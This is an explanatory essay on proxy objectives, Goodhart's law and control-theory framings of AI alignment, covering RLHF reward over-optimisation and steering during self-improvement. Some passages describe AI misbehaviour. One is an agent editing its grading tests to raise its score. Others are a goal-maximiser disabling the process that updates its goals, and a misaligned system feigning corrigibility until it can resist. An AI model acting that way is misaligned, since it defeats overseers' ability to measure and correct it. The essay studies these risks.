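# Proxy objectives and feedback in control models of AI alignment

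## The control loop, the proxy and the question

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that an AI system optimises in place of what its designers or users actually want. Training a machine-learning system requires a number to raise or lower, but good advice and honest answers have no such number, so developers choose a substitute. Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, borrows from two older fields. Economists and social scientists have studied what happens to a measure once people rely on it. Control engineers build devices that hold a quantity near a chosen value by measuring and correcting it. Ideas from both fields apply wherever a system's outputs change the measurements, or the people, that its objective comes from.

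### The parts of a control loop

A household thermostat illustrates nearly all the parts of a control loop. The occupant sets a target temperature, which engineers also call the set point or reference. A sensor measures the air temperature, and the controller compares the reading with the target and switches the furnace on or off. The controlled system, or plant, is whatever the controller acts on, here the furnace and the house together. Anything else that changes the temperature is a disturbance. The University of Illinois lecture course *ECE 486 Control Systems* lists opened doors, changes in the weather and the number of people indoors as examples.

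*An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook, describes how a thermostat controls a house's temperature one morning. It is 50°F outside, and at 6 a.m. the target steps from 55°F to 65°F. The furnace turns on, supplies heat faster than the house loses it, and runs until the room is slightly warmer than 65°F. Then it shuts off, the room cools to slightly below the target, and the cycle repeats. The controller needs to measure only the room temperature, not the outdoor temperature or the thickness of the insulation.

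Because the output returns to the controller, engineers call this arrangement closed-loop. An open-loop controller makes no use of the result: a boiler on a timer burns for the same hour in January and in April. A car's cruise control, the textbook's next example, puts numbers on the difference. Suppose each degree of throttle adds 10 mph and each 1% of uphill grade takes away 5 mph, so that the speed is $y = 10u - 5w$, with $u$ the throttle angle and $w$ the grade. An open-loop controller sets $u = r/10$ for a desired speed $r$. Ask it for 65 mph and the car does 65 on the flat and 60 on a 1% hill. A closed-loop controller reads the speedometer and sets $u = 10(r - y)$, which is ten degrees of throttle for every mph of shortfall. Substituting one equation into the other gives

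$$y = \frac{100}{101}\,r - \frac{5}{101}\,w .$$

The hill now slows the car by about 0.05 mph instead of 5. The 100 in the formula is the loop gain, the controller's gain of 10 multiplied by the car's gain of 10. It is the size of the change that returns to the start of the loop for each unit of change sent round it. With a loop gain of $L$, feedback divides the effect of a disturbance by $1 + L$ and brings the output to $L/(1+L)$ of the target. This car therefore settles at 64.4 mph on level ground, slightly below its target, and a higher gain would shrink that standing error.

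Engineers can raise the gain only so far. Feedback can destabilise a system that was steady without it, as when a public-address system is turned up too high and the loop from loudspeaker to microphone squeals. As FBSwiki's *Introduction* notes, feedback can also carry noise from the sensor into everything downstream.

### Goal, proxy and Goodhart's remark

The cruise-control calculations treat the speedometer as exact. Feedback can correct for hills, but not for a wrong reading, because the controller has no other measure of the car's speed. One of the textbook's authors found this out at home. Builders put new ovens against the other side of the wall that holds his thermostat, and now, when dinner bakes on a cold day, he freezes in his study. The loop is working perfectly, but it keeps the patch of wall at the thermostat, rather than the room, at the target temperature.

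His goal is a warm house. The proxy is the temperature of that patch of wall, a measurable quantity that the loop controls in place of the goal. The two move together for most of the winter, so the proxy is useful. More loop gain would not help the study, because it would only hold the temperature steadier at the wrong spot.

Central banks ran into a more damaging version of this problem in the 1970s. They could not set inflation directly, so they tried to control it by targeting the quantity of money. Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England, recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that each country tended to choose the measure of money that had so far kept the most stable relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and in most countries the breakdown seemed worst for the measure the authorities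 had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

Bank of England figures show such a collapse. In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, Hacche took equations of a type that an earlier Bank paper had judged accurate enough to guide monetary policy. He fitted them to data from late 1963 to autumn 1971, then used them to forecast the next ten quarters. M3, a broad measure that includes interest-bearing deposits, grew faster than predicted in nine of the ten, and in eight the gap was more than twice the equation's standard error. M1, a narrower measure, mostly grew as predicted.

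Hacche attributed the failure mainly to a 1971 reform that ended both ceilings on bank lending and an agreement among the big banks on interest rates. The banks began to compete for large deposits, and interest-bearing money became more attractive to hold. When he added the interest rate on certificates of deposit to the equations, the growth of M3 was easier to explain. This supports a narrower claim than the one people usually make in Goodhart's name. The regularity broke after the authorities changed how they controlled the banks, and we cannot separate the effect of that change from the effect of targeting M3 itself. Goodhart's remark came out of the same troubles. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, which reprints the Sydney paper, Goodhart (1984) called the experience of running the new system "troublesome and at times unhappy".

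Goodhart described the line as a throwaway joke based on limited observation. He contrasted it with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's more developed argument that people change their behaviour when the policy governing them changes. But *Goodhart's law* also discusses how the authorities themselves behave, which the Lucas critique leaves aside. Authorities that have set a target want to be seen to hit it, so they may change their own conduct or overlook manipulation by the people they regulate.

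The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. Her version is broader and less qualified than Goodhart's, which says that a relationship between two quantities tends to fail. A statistician can still count the money stock correctly long after it has stopped predicting inflation. Goodhart's wording is often more useful for AI, because a program can compute a score correctly even when the score no longer tracks what people want. The American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated a similar law in the same decade as Goodhart: the more a social indicator counts in decisions, the more it invites corruption and distorts the process it should monitor. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant,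 2018) later sorted such failures into four variants, some of which need no feedback.

### A language model in the loop

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that actions that earned a high reward become more likely. The reward is the only information in the procedure about what the program's designers want.

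For a chatbot no instrument supplies that number, so developers build one. They show people pairs of answers to the same question, record which answer each person prefers, and train a second program, the reward model, to predict the choices. The usual formula, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out, gives the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for a question $x$:

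$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big).$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give even odds of winning the comparison, a one-point lead gives a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding a thousand points to every score would not change it.

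*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method (RLHF) into three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect preferences and fit the reward model, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The parts correspond to those of the thermostat as follows.

| Part | Thermostat | Language model trained on human ratings |
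|---|---|---|
| Goal | a comfortable house | answers that serve the people who ask |
| Sensor | a thermometer on one wall | human raters, and the reward model that predicts them |
| Target | 65°F | the highest score within reach, by a standard that comes from the raters' preferences |
| Controller | the switch in the wall unit | the training algorithm |
| Controlled system | furnace and house | the language model and its answers |

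The thermostat analogy fits only loosely in places. A thermostat stops heating at 65°F, but preference scores have no such stopping point because the formula fixes only the differences between them, and training keeps pushing for higher scores. Optimisation pressure, which is how strongly a process selects for high values of the proxy, therefore has no natural end here. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and says this is why training tends to over-optimise and needs regularisation, which restrains how far training may move the model. The loop also has two sensors in a row, since raters stand in for the goal and the reward model stands in for the raters, and errors can enter at either step.

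Reinforcement learning textbooks also assign the roles differently, treating the learning program as the controller and its environment as the controlled system. Both descriptions are right, but at different stages. A language model is the controlled system during training, when the algorithm acts on it, and the controller once people use it, when its answers affect them, their files and whatever else it can reach.

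Human ratings are no longer the only sensor. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer training sequence that also includes a newer method, which rewards answers a program can verify, as in mathematics or coding. In that method the checking program replaces the reward model, but the structure of the control loop stays the same.

RLHF can have two feedback loops, one through the reward model and a larger one through the human raters. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses preferences gathered beforehand, from online RLHF, which gathers more during training. In offline RLHF, the reward model scores each new answer and training uses the scores to update the language model, so the first loop is closed. The larger loop stays open until someone collects new comparisons, because no person rates what the updated model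 writes.

### Four ways back into the loop

Diagrams of a thermostat usually show a single arrow from the output back to the controller, but an AI system's outputs can return by other routes. A feedback path is any causal route by which a system's output later changes one of its own inputs, and four such paths matter for proxy objectives. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of three. It reviews 24 papers on automated decisions in areas such as lending, hiring and news recommendation, and sorts the loops found in them by the part of the system that each decision alters.

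A system's outputs can change the people and data it measures. A lender who charges more interest to borrowers predicted to be risky makes them more likely to default, and if those defaults go into the next round of training, they seem to confirm the prediction. When a speech assistant works badly for non-native speakers, some stop using it. The developer then collects fewer of their voices, and the product may get worse for those who remain. A measurement can also change when a person's interests don't, because the minutes they spend on a video depend on which videos the recommender offered.

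News recommendations can shift a reader's political opinions, so a recommender that tries to match those opinions has a target that it helped to change. Newer thermostats can affect their own targets in a milder way, because they learn the set point from a household's habits. If a family got used to wearing jumpers in a cool house, the thermostat would learn to keep it cool. These targets are influenceable, unlike a fixed target, which the controller's outputs cannot change.

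The **reward channel** is the whole physical and computational route by which a score reaches the learner. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* repeats a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees. A supervisor found the batch dangerously hot and the worker holding the thermometer under a cold tap. They got out just before the explosion. The ovens behind the thermostat also distorted a reading, but the furnace didn't cause that, so the house had a bad sensor and no extra feedback path. At the factory, an extra path ran directly from the controller's own action to the sensor. None of the five loops that Pagan and colleagues describe is of this kind. An AI agent with permission to edit the tests that grade its code does have such a path, because it can raise its score without improving the code.

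A system's decisions can affect the data used to train the next model. A hiring algorithm gets data on how good candidates were only for those the firm hired, and predictive policing records crime only where the police patrol. Retraining on new data does not create a feedback loop by itself. Pagan and colleagues class a system as open-loop with a memory if the new examples would have arrived whatever it decided. In online RLHF, the model affects its next training data by design, because raters compare answers that the current model wrote.

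A feedback path is not always harmful. The thermostat works only because it has one, and Pagan and colleagues found loops that reduce bias as well as loops that entrench it. The danger is in reasoning from a diagram with an omitted path, one that exists in the world but not in the diagram. According to Pagan and colleagues, this is why corrections for unfairness that worked at first often did worse after several rounds of decisions. Their designers had apparently assumed that the system would not change.

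Every usable model leaves something out. The cruise-control calculations ignore the time a car takes to respond, but they predict its steady speed on a hill well. A model with the same omission could not predict a loudspeaker's squeal, which depends on how the system responds over time. A furnace warms the street slightly, but heating engineers can leave the street out of the control loop without harm. Published control models of alignment also omit things, and some of these omissions may be equally harmless. When can a model of an AI system leave out one of these four paths and still give the right answer about whether optimising the proxy serves the goal?

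## How a proxy fails when nothing feeds back

A proxy can fail even if optimising it doesn't change anyone's behaviour, the data or the measuring instrument. Suppose a firm hires the ten best scorers on an aptitude test. The recruits will probably be a little less able than their scores suggested, even though they sat the test before the firm chose anyone and the choice didn't change any scores. Such losses are the baseline for judging whether a model omits a feedback path. If a model without feedback already predicts an observed failure, that failure is not evidence that the model is missing a path.

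### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant sort these failures by mechanism. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high score on any inexact proxy also selects for the gap between the proxy and the goal. The firm's recruits were both more able and luckier than the other candidates, but only their ability will last.

In extremal Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The proxy may rest on too simple a formula, such as a straight line that fits a short stretch of a curve, while selection favours cases far beyond that stretch. Or the world may work differently in that region. For example, a wind gauge may read low in winds above its design limit, which makes the damage forecast too mild. Reward models are prone to extremal Goodhart. Early in training, higher scores go with better answers. But once the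 answers stop resembling the reward model's own training data, the score depends mainly on superficial features that usually accompany quality, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

Regressional and extremal failures can occur when someone simply selects among options whose scores and true worth are already fixed. In causal Goodhart, an action changes the relationship between score and true worth. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a planner who uses wind speeds to decide where to put windmills and builds so many that they slow the wind. In adversarial Goodhart, other people respond to the metric in pursuit of their own aims, as in the possibly apocryphal story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras.

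Causal and adversarial failures can involve feedback, but don't always. A planner who builds windmills once from an old wind map makes a mistake that involves no feedback loop. If the planner measures the wind again before siting more, there is a feedback path, because the existing windmills have changed an input to the new decision.

### When the score is goal plus error

The simplest model of a proxy writes the score $M$ of each option as its true worth $G$ plus an error $\xi$:

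$$M = G + \xi .$$

Let $G$ and $\xi$ be independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance, and suppose some option scores 4 above average. Nothing distinguishes the two parts statistically, so their expected values must be the same. They add up to 4, so the option is worth 2 in expectation. With unequal variances the rule becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(\xi)}\, m ,$$

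and if the error has three times the variance of the goal, a score of 4 is worth only 1.

This is pure regressional Goodhart, and it is mild. An option's expected value is only half its score, but a higher score still means a higher expected value. An option that scores 8 has an expected value of 4, and picking the top scorer remains the best policy. Anyone who knows the variances can discount the scores in advance.

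Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the error depend on the goal while keeping both normally distributed. They prove that if the goal varies more than the error, the goal's expected value grows without limit as selection tightens, while the correlation between score and goal among the selected options falls to zero. They call this case "benign". The correlation vanishes because options above a very high threshold have nearly equal scores, and the small differences between them predict little. In a normal model, a proxy that is initially positively correlated with the goal stays worth optimising however strong the selection.

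Heavy-tailed errors change the result. An error has a heavy tail if extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution, though still rare. The standard example is a power law, whose probability density shrinks in proportion to $x^{-\beta}$. Suppose the goal value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and an option has a score of 100. Its error must then be between 99 and 100. If the error is normal with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 99 is about $e^{99.5}$ times as likely as an error of 100, so the option almost certainly has a goal value near 1. If the error follows a power law with $\beta = 3.5$, an error of 99 is only 3.6% more likely than one of 100. The expected goal value is then about 0.503, barely above the 0.5 expected from a random pick.

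*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out several such pairings. It calls Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful.

| Goal | Error | Expected goal as selection tightens |
|---|---|---|
| normal | normal | keeps rising |
| uniform between 0 and 1 | exponential | rises, then levels off |
| uniform between 0 and 1 | power law | rises, then falls back to the average of all options |
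| power law | power law with a thinner tail than the goal's | keeps rising |
| exponential, with no lower limit | power law, with the thickest tail for the worst options | eventually falls without limit |

The error is independent of the goal in every row except the last. When it is independent, a better option needs a smaller error in its favour to clear any given threshold, so the selected options are on average at least as good as a random pick. Over-optimisation can then erase the whole gain from selection, but it can't leave people worse off on average than no selection. Selection can do worse than a random pick only if the error depends on the goal, with bad options more likely to get scores that are far too high.

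The error also depends on the goal in Majka and El-Mhamdi's second model, where low-value options tend to get the largest errors. The expected value of the goal falls to its minimum as selection tightens, and it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, the reverse of the usual rule. To predict how selection will affect the goal, we therefore need to know which options get the extreme errors as well as how heavy the tail is.

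El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a strict rule of thumb from the heavy-tailed cases. If score and goal have a correlation of $\rho$, selecting a smaller fraction than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$ can be counterproductive. For $\rho = 0.9$, that means selecting at least the top 49%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. But the rule fits a goal with an upper limit. When the goal also follows a power law, selection may become counterproductive only at a much smaller fraction. In one of their examples, this happens around the top one in four million, rather than at about the top one in 256 as the rule would predict.

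Nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can measure the tail of the error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes that developers cannot locate the breaking point in advance. It treats the strong form of Goodhart's law as a plausible default and calls for a limit on optimisation. The theorems alone don't support that default, because they cover only a few distributions, and not knowing a tail's shape is not evidence that it is heavy. A better reason, which the paper also gives, is that errors can grow along any of the many dimensions that a proxy leaves out.

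### Limited resources and neglected attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), turned that idea into a model. People value several attributes of the world, resources are limited, and an AI system raises, step by step, a proxy that counts only some of the attributes. In their example, the designers of a recommender care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users have finite attention, so the model caps the sum of the squares of the four values at 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

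Suppose that revenue and engagement, which make up the proxy, start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being start at 7 each, for a true utility of 16. Shifting resources towards the proxy helps at first, and true utility reaches its maximum of 20 when all four are at 5. But the proxy is then only 10, and the system can still raise it. The proxy peaks at about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.07 each and the other two have dropped to zero. True utility is then also about 14.1, less than at the start.

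If the process settles, it drives every attribute outside the proxy to its lowest possible value, because any resources left in those attributes could be used to raise the proxy further. Whether this makes people worse off depends on how they value the attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider the set of feasible states that are at least as good as some chosen level. Their condition is that this set is compact for every level, which means roughly that it includes its edges and does not extend to infinity. Moving far enough in any direction then leads to a state that is infeasible or worse than the chosen level. They prove that this condition holds exactly when optimising any incomplete proxy makes people arbitrarily worse off, provided that a neglected attribute can fall low enough.

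The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because of that proviso. Neth's example has two non-negative attributes, $x$ and $y$, with utility $x + y$ and the constraint $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. Maximising $x$ alone ends at a utility of about 4.25, which is a loss for a world that started at (3, 3) but a gain for one that started at (2, 2). Compactness holds in both cases. The condition is too strong because it fails for any utility function with a lower limit, and surely optimising a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

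Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some neglected attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible world with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Under this condition, optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than when they started. The condition repairs both faults, but it comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it only remains to prove that optimisation pushes the neglected attributes to their minimum. Its advantage is that people can debate whether it holds in a real case, for instance by asking whether any amount of revenue would make up for a site with no community well-being left.

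Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy is to change the proxy at regular intervals. Each time, a person looks at the state of the world and either gives the system a new proxy built from the attributes that currently matter most or switches the system off. This guarantees improvement only if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts. If the system may waste resources, the best the person can guarantee is no gain, by switching it off at once. To reach the best possible state, the system must also hold constant every attribute outside the current proxy.

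Neth objects that the person would have to know how much each attribute matters in each state, but people use proxies because they can't measure such things. He suggests a more modest version, in which people optimise the best proxy they have, stop when things are visibly getting worse, and then look for a better proxy. They only need to be able to tell whether life is improving, but this approach doesn't guarantee that they will reach the best state, or even gain anything.

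### Why the true reward turns down

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues looked for the same rise and fall in simulated worlds small enough for exact calculation, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. In each world they drew a true reward at random, made ten proxies by blending it with increasing amounts of an unrelated random reward, and raised the optimisation pressure in steps. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, which shows that the fall is common but not inevitable. That share depends on how they made the proxies, so it can't be used to estimate how often a developer's proxy will fail.

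Their explanation is geometric. They describe each policy, a program's rule for choosing actions, by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The achievable descriptions form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction through this solid, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction. Training on the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If the proxy and the true reward are less than 90° apart, the true reward rises too, until the path hits a face and has to follow it. Moving along the face still increases the proxy reward but may reduce the true reward. Each new face bends the path further from the proxy's direction, so the risk grows with optimisation pressure. As in the recommender example, any fall in the true reward comes from limits on what is achievable.

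The same picture gives a rule for when to stop training. Suppose developers know the true reward lies within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy. While the path is less than $90° - \theta$ from the proxy's direction, every reward within $\theta$ of the proxy is still rising. Training should therefore stop once the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below $\sin\theta$ times its maximum. If $\theta$ is 30°, the threshold is half the maximum.

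In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind of world. This is because it guards against the worst reward function within the angle $\theta$ of the proxy, and the true one is usually less bad. The rule also needs a reliable bound on $\theta$, and its guarantee no longer holds if the true reward function is further from the proxy than the developers believe.

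### Over-optimisation curves for reward models

With language models, researchers can measure the curve directly. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton ran an experiment that later work still copies. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, and optimised against a proxy while tracking the gold score. They measured optimisation pressure by how far the distribution of answers had moved from the original model's, expressed as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Picking the best of $N$ answers corresponds to a divergence of $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or about 8 for the best of 8,192. The gold score rose roughly with the square root of the divergence and then declined. Larger reward models and more data made the curve less pronounced, but they found no clean rule for the effect of data.

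Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They model answers as independent draws from a normal distribution of gold rewards and prove that the gain $\Delta$ over the original model satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}} .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the gold rewards, $K$ the permitted divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons in the training data, and $p$ the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, more optimisation can't raise the limit and risks fitting the proxy's mistakes. More data helps, but very slowly. Doubling $\sqrt{\log M}$ from its value at 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion comparisons.

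Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached. $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97–99% of the variation in these peaks when the labels were noise-free, and 95–96% when added noise flipped about a third of them. Growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse. Plain $\log M$ fitted about as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the smallest proxy, so the evidence is stronger for very slow growth than for the exact formula.

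True reward can fall from its peak and still end higher than it started. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) includes a model with five possible outputs, small enough to solve exactly. As optimisation gets stronger, true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then drops to 0.40. With a slightly different error in the proxy, however, a more restricted method of optimisation ends with a true reward of 0.04 and a proxy reward of 0.87.

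Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove more generally, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy will bring about catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. Such an agent would do better to act on no information at all. But for any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy that improves on the present if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. They call this Goldilocks' Law.

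### What these models hold fixed

In all of these models, the true goal is a function that optimisation cannot change. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorems also fix how goal and error are distributed over the options, so tighter selection changes only which options are chosen. Karwowski and colleagues' agents act on their surroundings and respond to what happens, which makes a loop in the ordinary engineering sense, but both rewards and the rules of the world stay the same. Aouad and colleagues used a fixed pool of answers and a fixed gold model. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy adds a feedback path through a person who watches the system and rewrites its proxy, but that person's values never change. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that a deployed model can change the data it learns from, but for simplicity they stay "in the static framework".

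We should therefore expect true performance to rise and then fall even without any feedback path, so we can't tell from the shape of the curve whether one exists. Testing on a fixed pool of options can help separate the causes. If researchers score all the options beforehand and then select harder and harder, any loss they find is part of the baseline that occurs without feedback. An extra loss that appears only after deployment may come from a feedback path or from unrelated differences between deployment and the test.

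El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a case in which a path exists but the developers underestimate it. A recommender shows a user a series of items, each of which is a number, and the user asks for higher or lower ones. The user's stated preference drifts towards the average of the items already shown. The developers' measure gives the user's original taste as much weight as 50 past items, when the correct figure is 5. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The algorithm that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099 points, scored only 986 on the goal, while the best candidate scored 56,539 on the goal. Part of that gap comes from the scoring formula, which gives up to 100,000 points a round for a near-exact match and almost nothing for a loose one. A test on a fixed record of past users would still have missed the drift.

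## Control models of alignment and what they hold fixed

Tests on past data miss the changes that a system causes after release, so the obvious remedy is to keep measuring and correcting the system. Several researchers have built on this idea, describing alignment as steering that continues as long as the system runs, rather than as an objective that developers must get exactly right at the start. Steering still requires some things to stay fixed, such as the destination, and the proposals differ in what they hold fixed.

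### Human data as the sensor

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, considers a self-driving car that has to get from San Francisco to Los Angeles without sensors. Computing all the steering in advance would require predicting every gust, patch of road and other car. In practice, small errors would accumulate until the car crashed. A car with sensors needs much less foresight. For many motion tasks, engineers can prove that a feedback controller will reach its goal safely despite any disturbance up to a certain size. Without feedback, there is usually some disturbance that would ruin any given plan.

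Shah compares the car without sensors to trying to learn, once and for all, a function that ranks every possible future by how much people would want it. The alternative is an AI system that keeps collecting data about what people want and acts on its latest estimate. In this analogy, human data is the sensor, and the wind and traffic are changes in people's values as new technologies arrive. Shah asks only that any alignment proposal have some way to take in what people want in circumstances very different from today's, which needn't mean checking every few minutes.

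Shah also points out that the comparison is imperfect, because the car's designers know where Los Angeles is but people don't fully know what they want. They can't always tell the system how far off course it is, so someone also has to manage the process by which people find out what they want. Shah lists manipulation among the dangers here. He adds that the most straightforward design, a system that maximises its current estimate of what people want, has a reason to disable the process that updates the estimate, because an update would direct its later actions towards a different goal.

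In control theory, a disturbance comes from outside the loop. In the driving example, the wind doesn't depend on how the car steers. But AI systems are among the new technologies that change people's values, so some of the disturbance would come from the AI system itself. Shah acknowledges this effect in a remark about manipulation, but the driving example doesn't include it.

### Steering a rocket through self-improvement

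Beren Millidge's *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem* (2025) applies the idea to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help to build their own more capable successors. A common worry is that developers must give the first system exactly the right values, because any error will carry over into far more powerful ones. Millidge compares relying on exact initial values to launching a rocket to Mars at exactly the right angle and never steering it. Along a straight line of 225 million km, an aim that is off by a tenth of a degree misses by about 390,000 km, and Mars is less than 7,000 km across. That plan can't work, but a rocket that is steered along the way can still reach Mars.

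A one-line model shows what steering adds. Let $e_t$ be the system's distance from its intended values after round $t$ of self-improvement, and suppose that each round multiplies this error by $a$. A controller measures the error and subtracts $k$ times its size:

$$e_{t+1} = (a - k)\,e_t .$$

If $a$ is 1.5 and nobody corrects the error, it grows 58-fold in ten rounds. With $k = 1$, the error halves every round, leaving less than a thousandth of it after ten rounds.

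This illustrates two of the benefits that Millidge claims for feedback. The starting error matters much less, although feedback can't save a rocket that starts out pointing at the ground. Developers also need only a rough idea of the dynamics, because $k = 1$ shrinks the error for any $a$ between 0 and 2. The third claimed benefit is that a controller can be far simpler than the system it controls. A thermostat works without a model of air currents, and hunger and thirst keep complicated animals alive. Millidge therefore hopes that fairly weak AI systems could steer much stronger ones. Hunger only partly supports this hope, since people can get around it by dieting or drinking sugar-free cola, and Millidge grants that such control isn't foolproof.

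The loop would need several things that nobody has yet built in full:

- **Sensors.** These would be behavioural tests and methods for reading a model's internal workings. They would have to cover most of the ways in which values can go wrong, and run quickly.
- **Actuators.** An actuator is whatever pushes the system back towards its target, such as further training or direct edits to the model. Developers needn't know exactly how strongly it acts, but they must know the direction: a dial marked "go left" must not turn the car right.
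- **A target.** Someone has to define mathematically both the intended state and the distance from it.
- **Short delays.** A long gap between an error and its correction can make a controllable system uncontrollable. Software has an advantage here, because developers may be able to pause an AI system after each round while they test it.

Millidge also wants to start with a well-aligned model that accepts correction, so that the system helps its controller or at least doesn't work against it. Control keeps the system near its target, and a system near its target is easy to control, so a system that starts out well aligned should stay that way, almost by induction. This argument works for small errors in a cooperative system, but it doesn't cover a system that passes the tests for some reason other than being aligned.

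### Objections to the rocket analogy

One reader of Millidge's post replied that control theory solves a problem AI developers don't have. Engineers need it because a furnace or a thruster gives them only limited influence over a system. Developers can change any weight in a model, so they could train against misalignment if they could measure it reliably. But they lack a clear target and a way to measure the distance from it, and "controllers are only as good as the feedback you send them".

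The claim about direct influence goes too far, because developers can have access to every weight without knowing which changes will produce good behaviour in new situations. The point about measurement still holds, because the controller in the one-line model acts on the error it measures. If the measured error differs from the real one, raising the gain doesn't help, as with the thermostat that shares a wall with the ovens.

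Another reader, who doesn't share the pessimists' conclusions, thought that Millidge had misdescribed their argument. Pessimists argue that the first system already has the wrong goals and accepts correction only because it is too weak to gain from resisting. Its successors have the same wrong goals and more power to pursue them, so the argument doesn't need small errors to grow from one system to the next. In the one-line model, $a$ would be 1 and the error would never grow, but the sensor would read zero until the system was strong enough to resist. This objection is harder to meet because the feedback loop would have no signal to correct against until then. Any answer has to come from better sensors that could detect wrong goals before a system acts on them.

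In replies about the dynamics, one reader called control theory "a framework at best" because nobody knows the physics of self-improvement the way rocket engineers know the physics of flight. Another argued that important properties of AI systems may change suddenly at certain levels of capability, so past trends give little warning. The same reader suggested that self-improvement could create its own loop, in which a system that pursues goals more actively also works to strengthen that tendency. Such a loop might raise $a$ from round to round, and a controller with $k = 1$ no longer stabilizes the system once $a$ passes 2.

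*SAHOO* (2026) describes a working control loop roughly of the kind Millidge has in mind. Its sensor is a Goal Drift Index, which combines changes in the meaning, wording, structure and statistical distribution of a system's outputs. Separate constraints stop the system from trading alignment for capability. On three types of benchmark task, quality improved while the alignment measures stayed stable. But the index measures change from an earlier state, so a system that started with the wrong goals and kept them could look stable. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies cybernetics to AI agents, still lists runaway drift in objectives among the open problems of recursive self-improvement.

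### A linear model with a constant target

Millidge gives no equations. Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that alignment research needs them and sets out a small example:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - u_t + \xi_t, \qquad y_t = c^\top w_t + v_t .$$

The vector $w_t$ holds the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and $u_t$ is the update that the training algorithm applies. The noise $\xi_t$ arises because each update uses only a small batch of data. The score $y_t$, which could be a toxicity rating of the model's outputs, is a linear combination of the weights, with known, constant coefficients $c$, plus independent measurement noise $v_t$. The aim is to keep $y_t$ near a constant target $y^*$.

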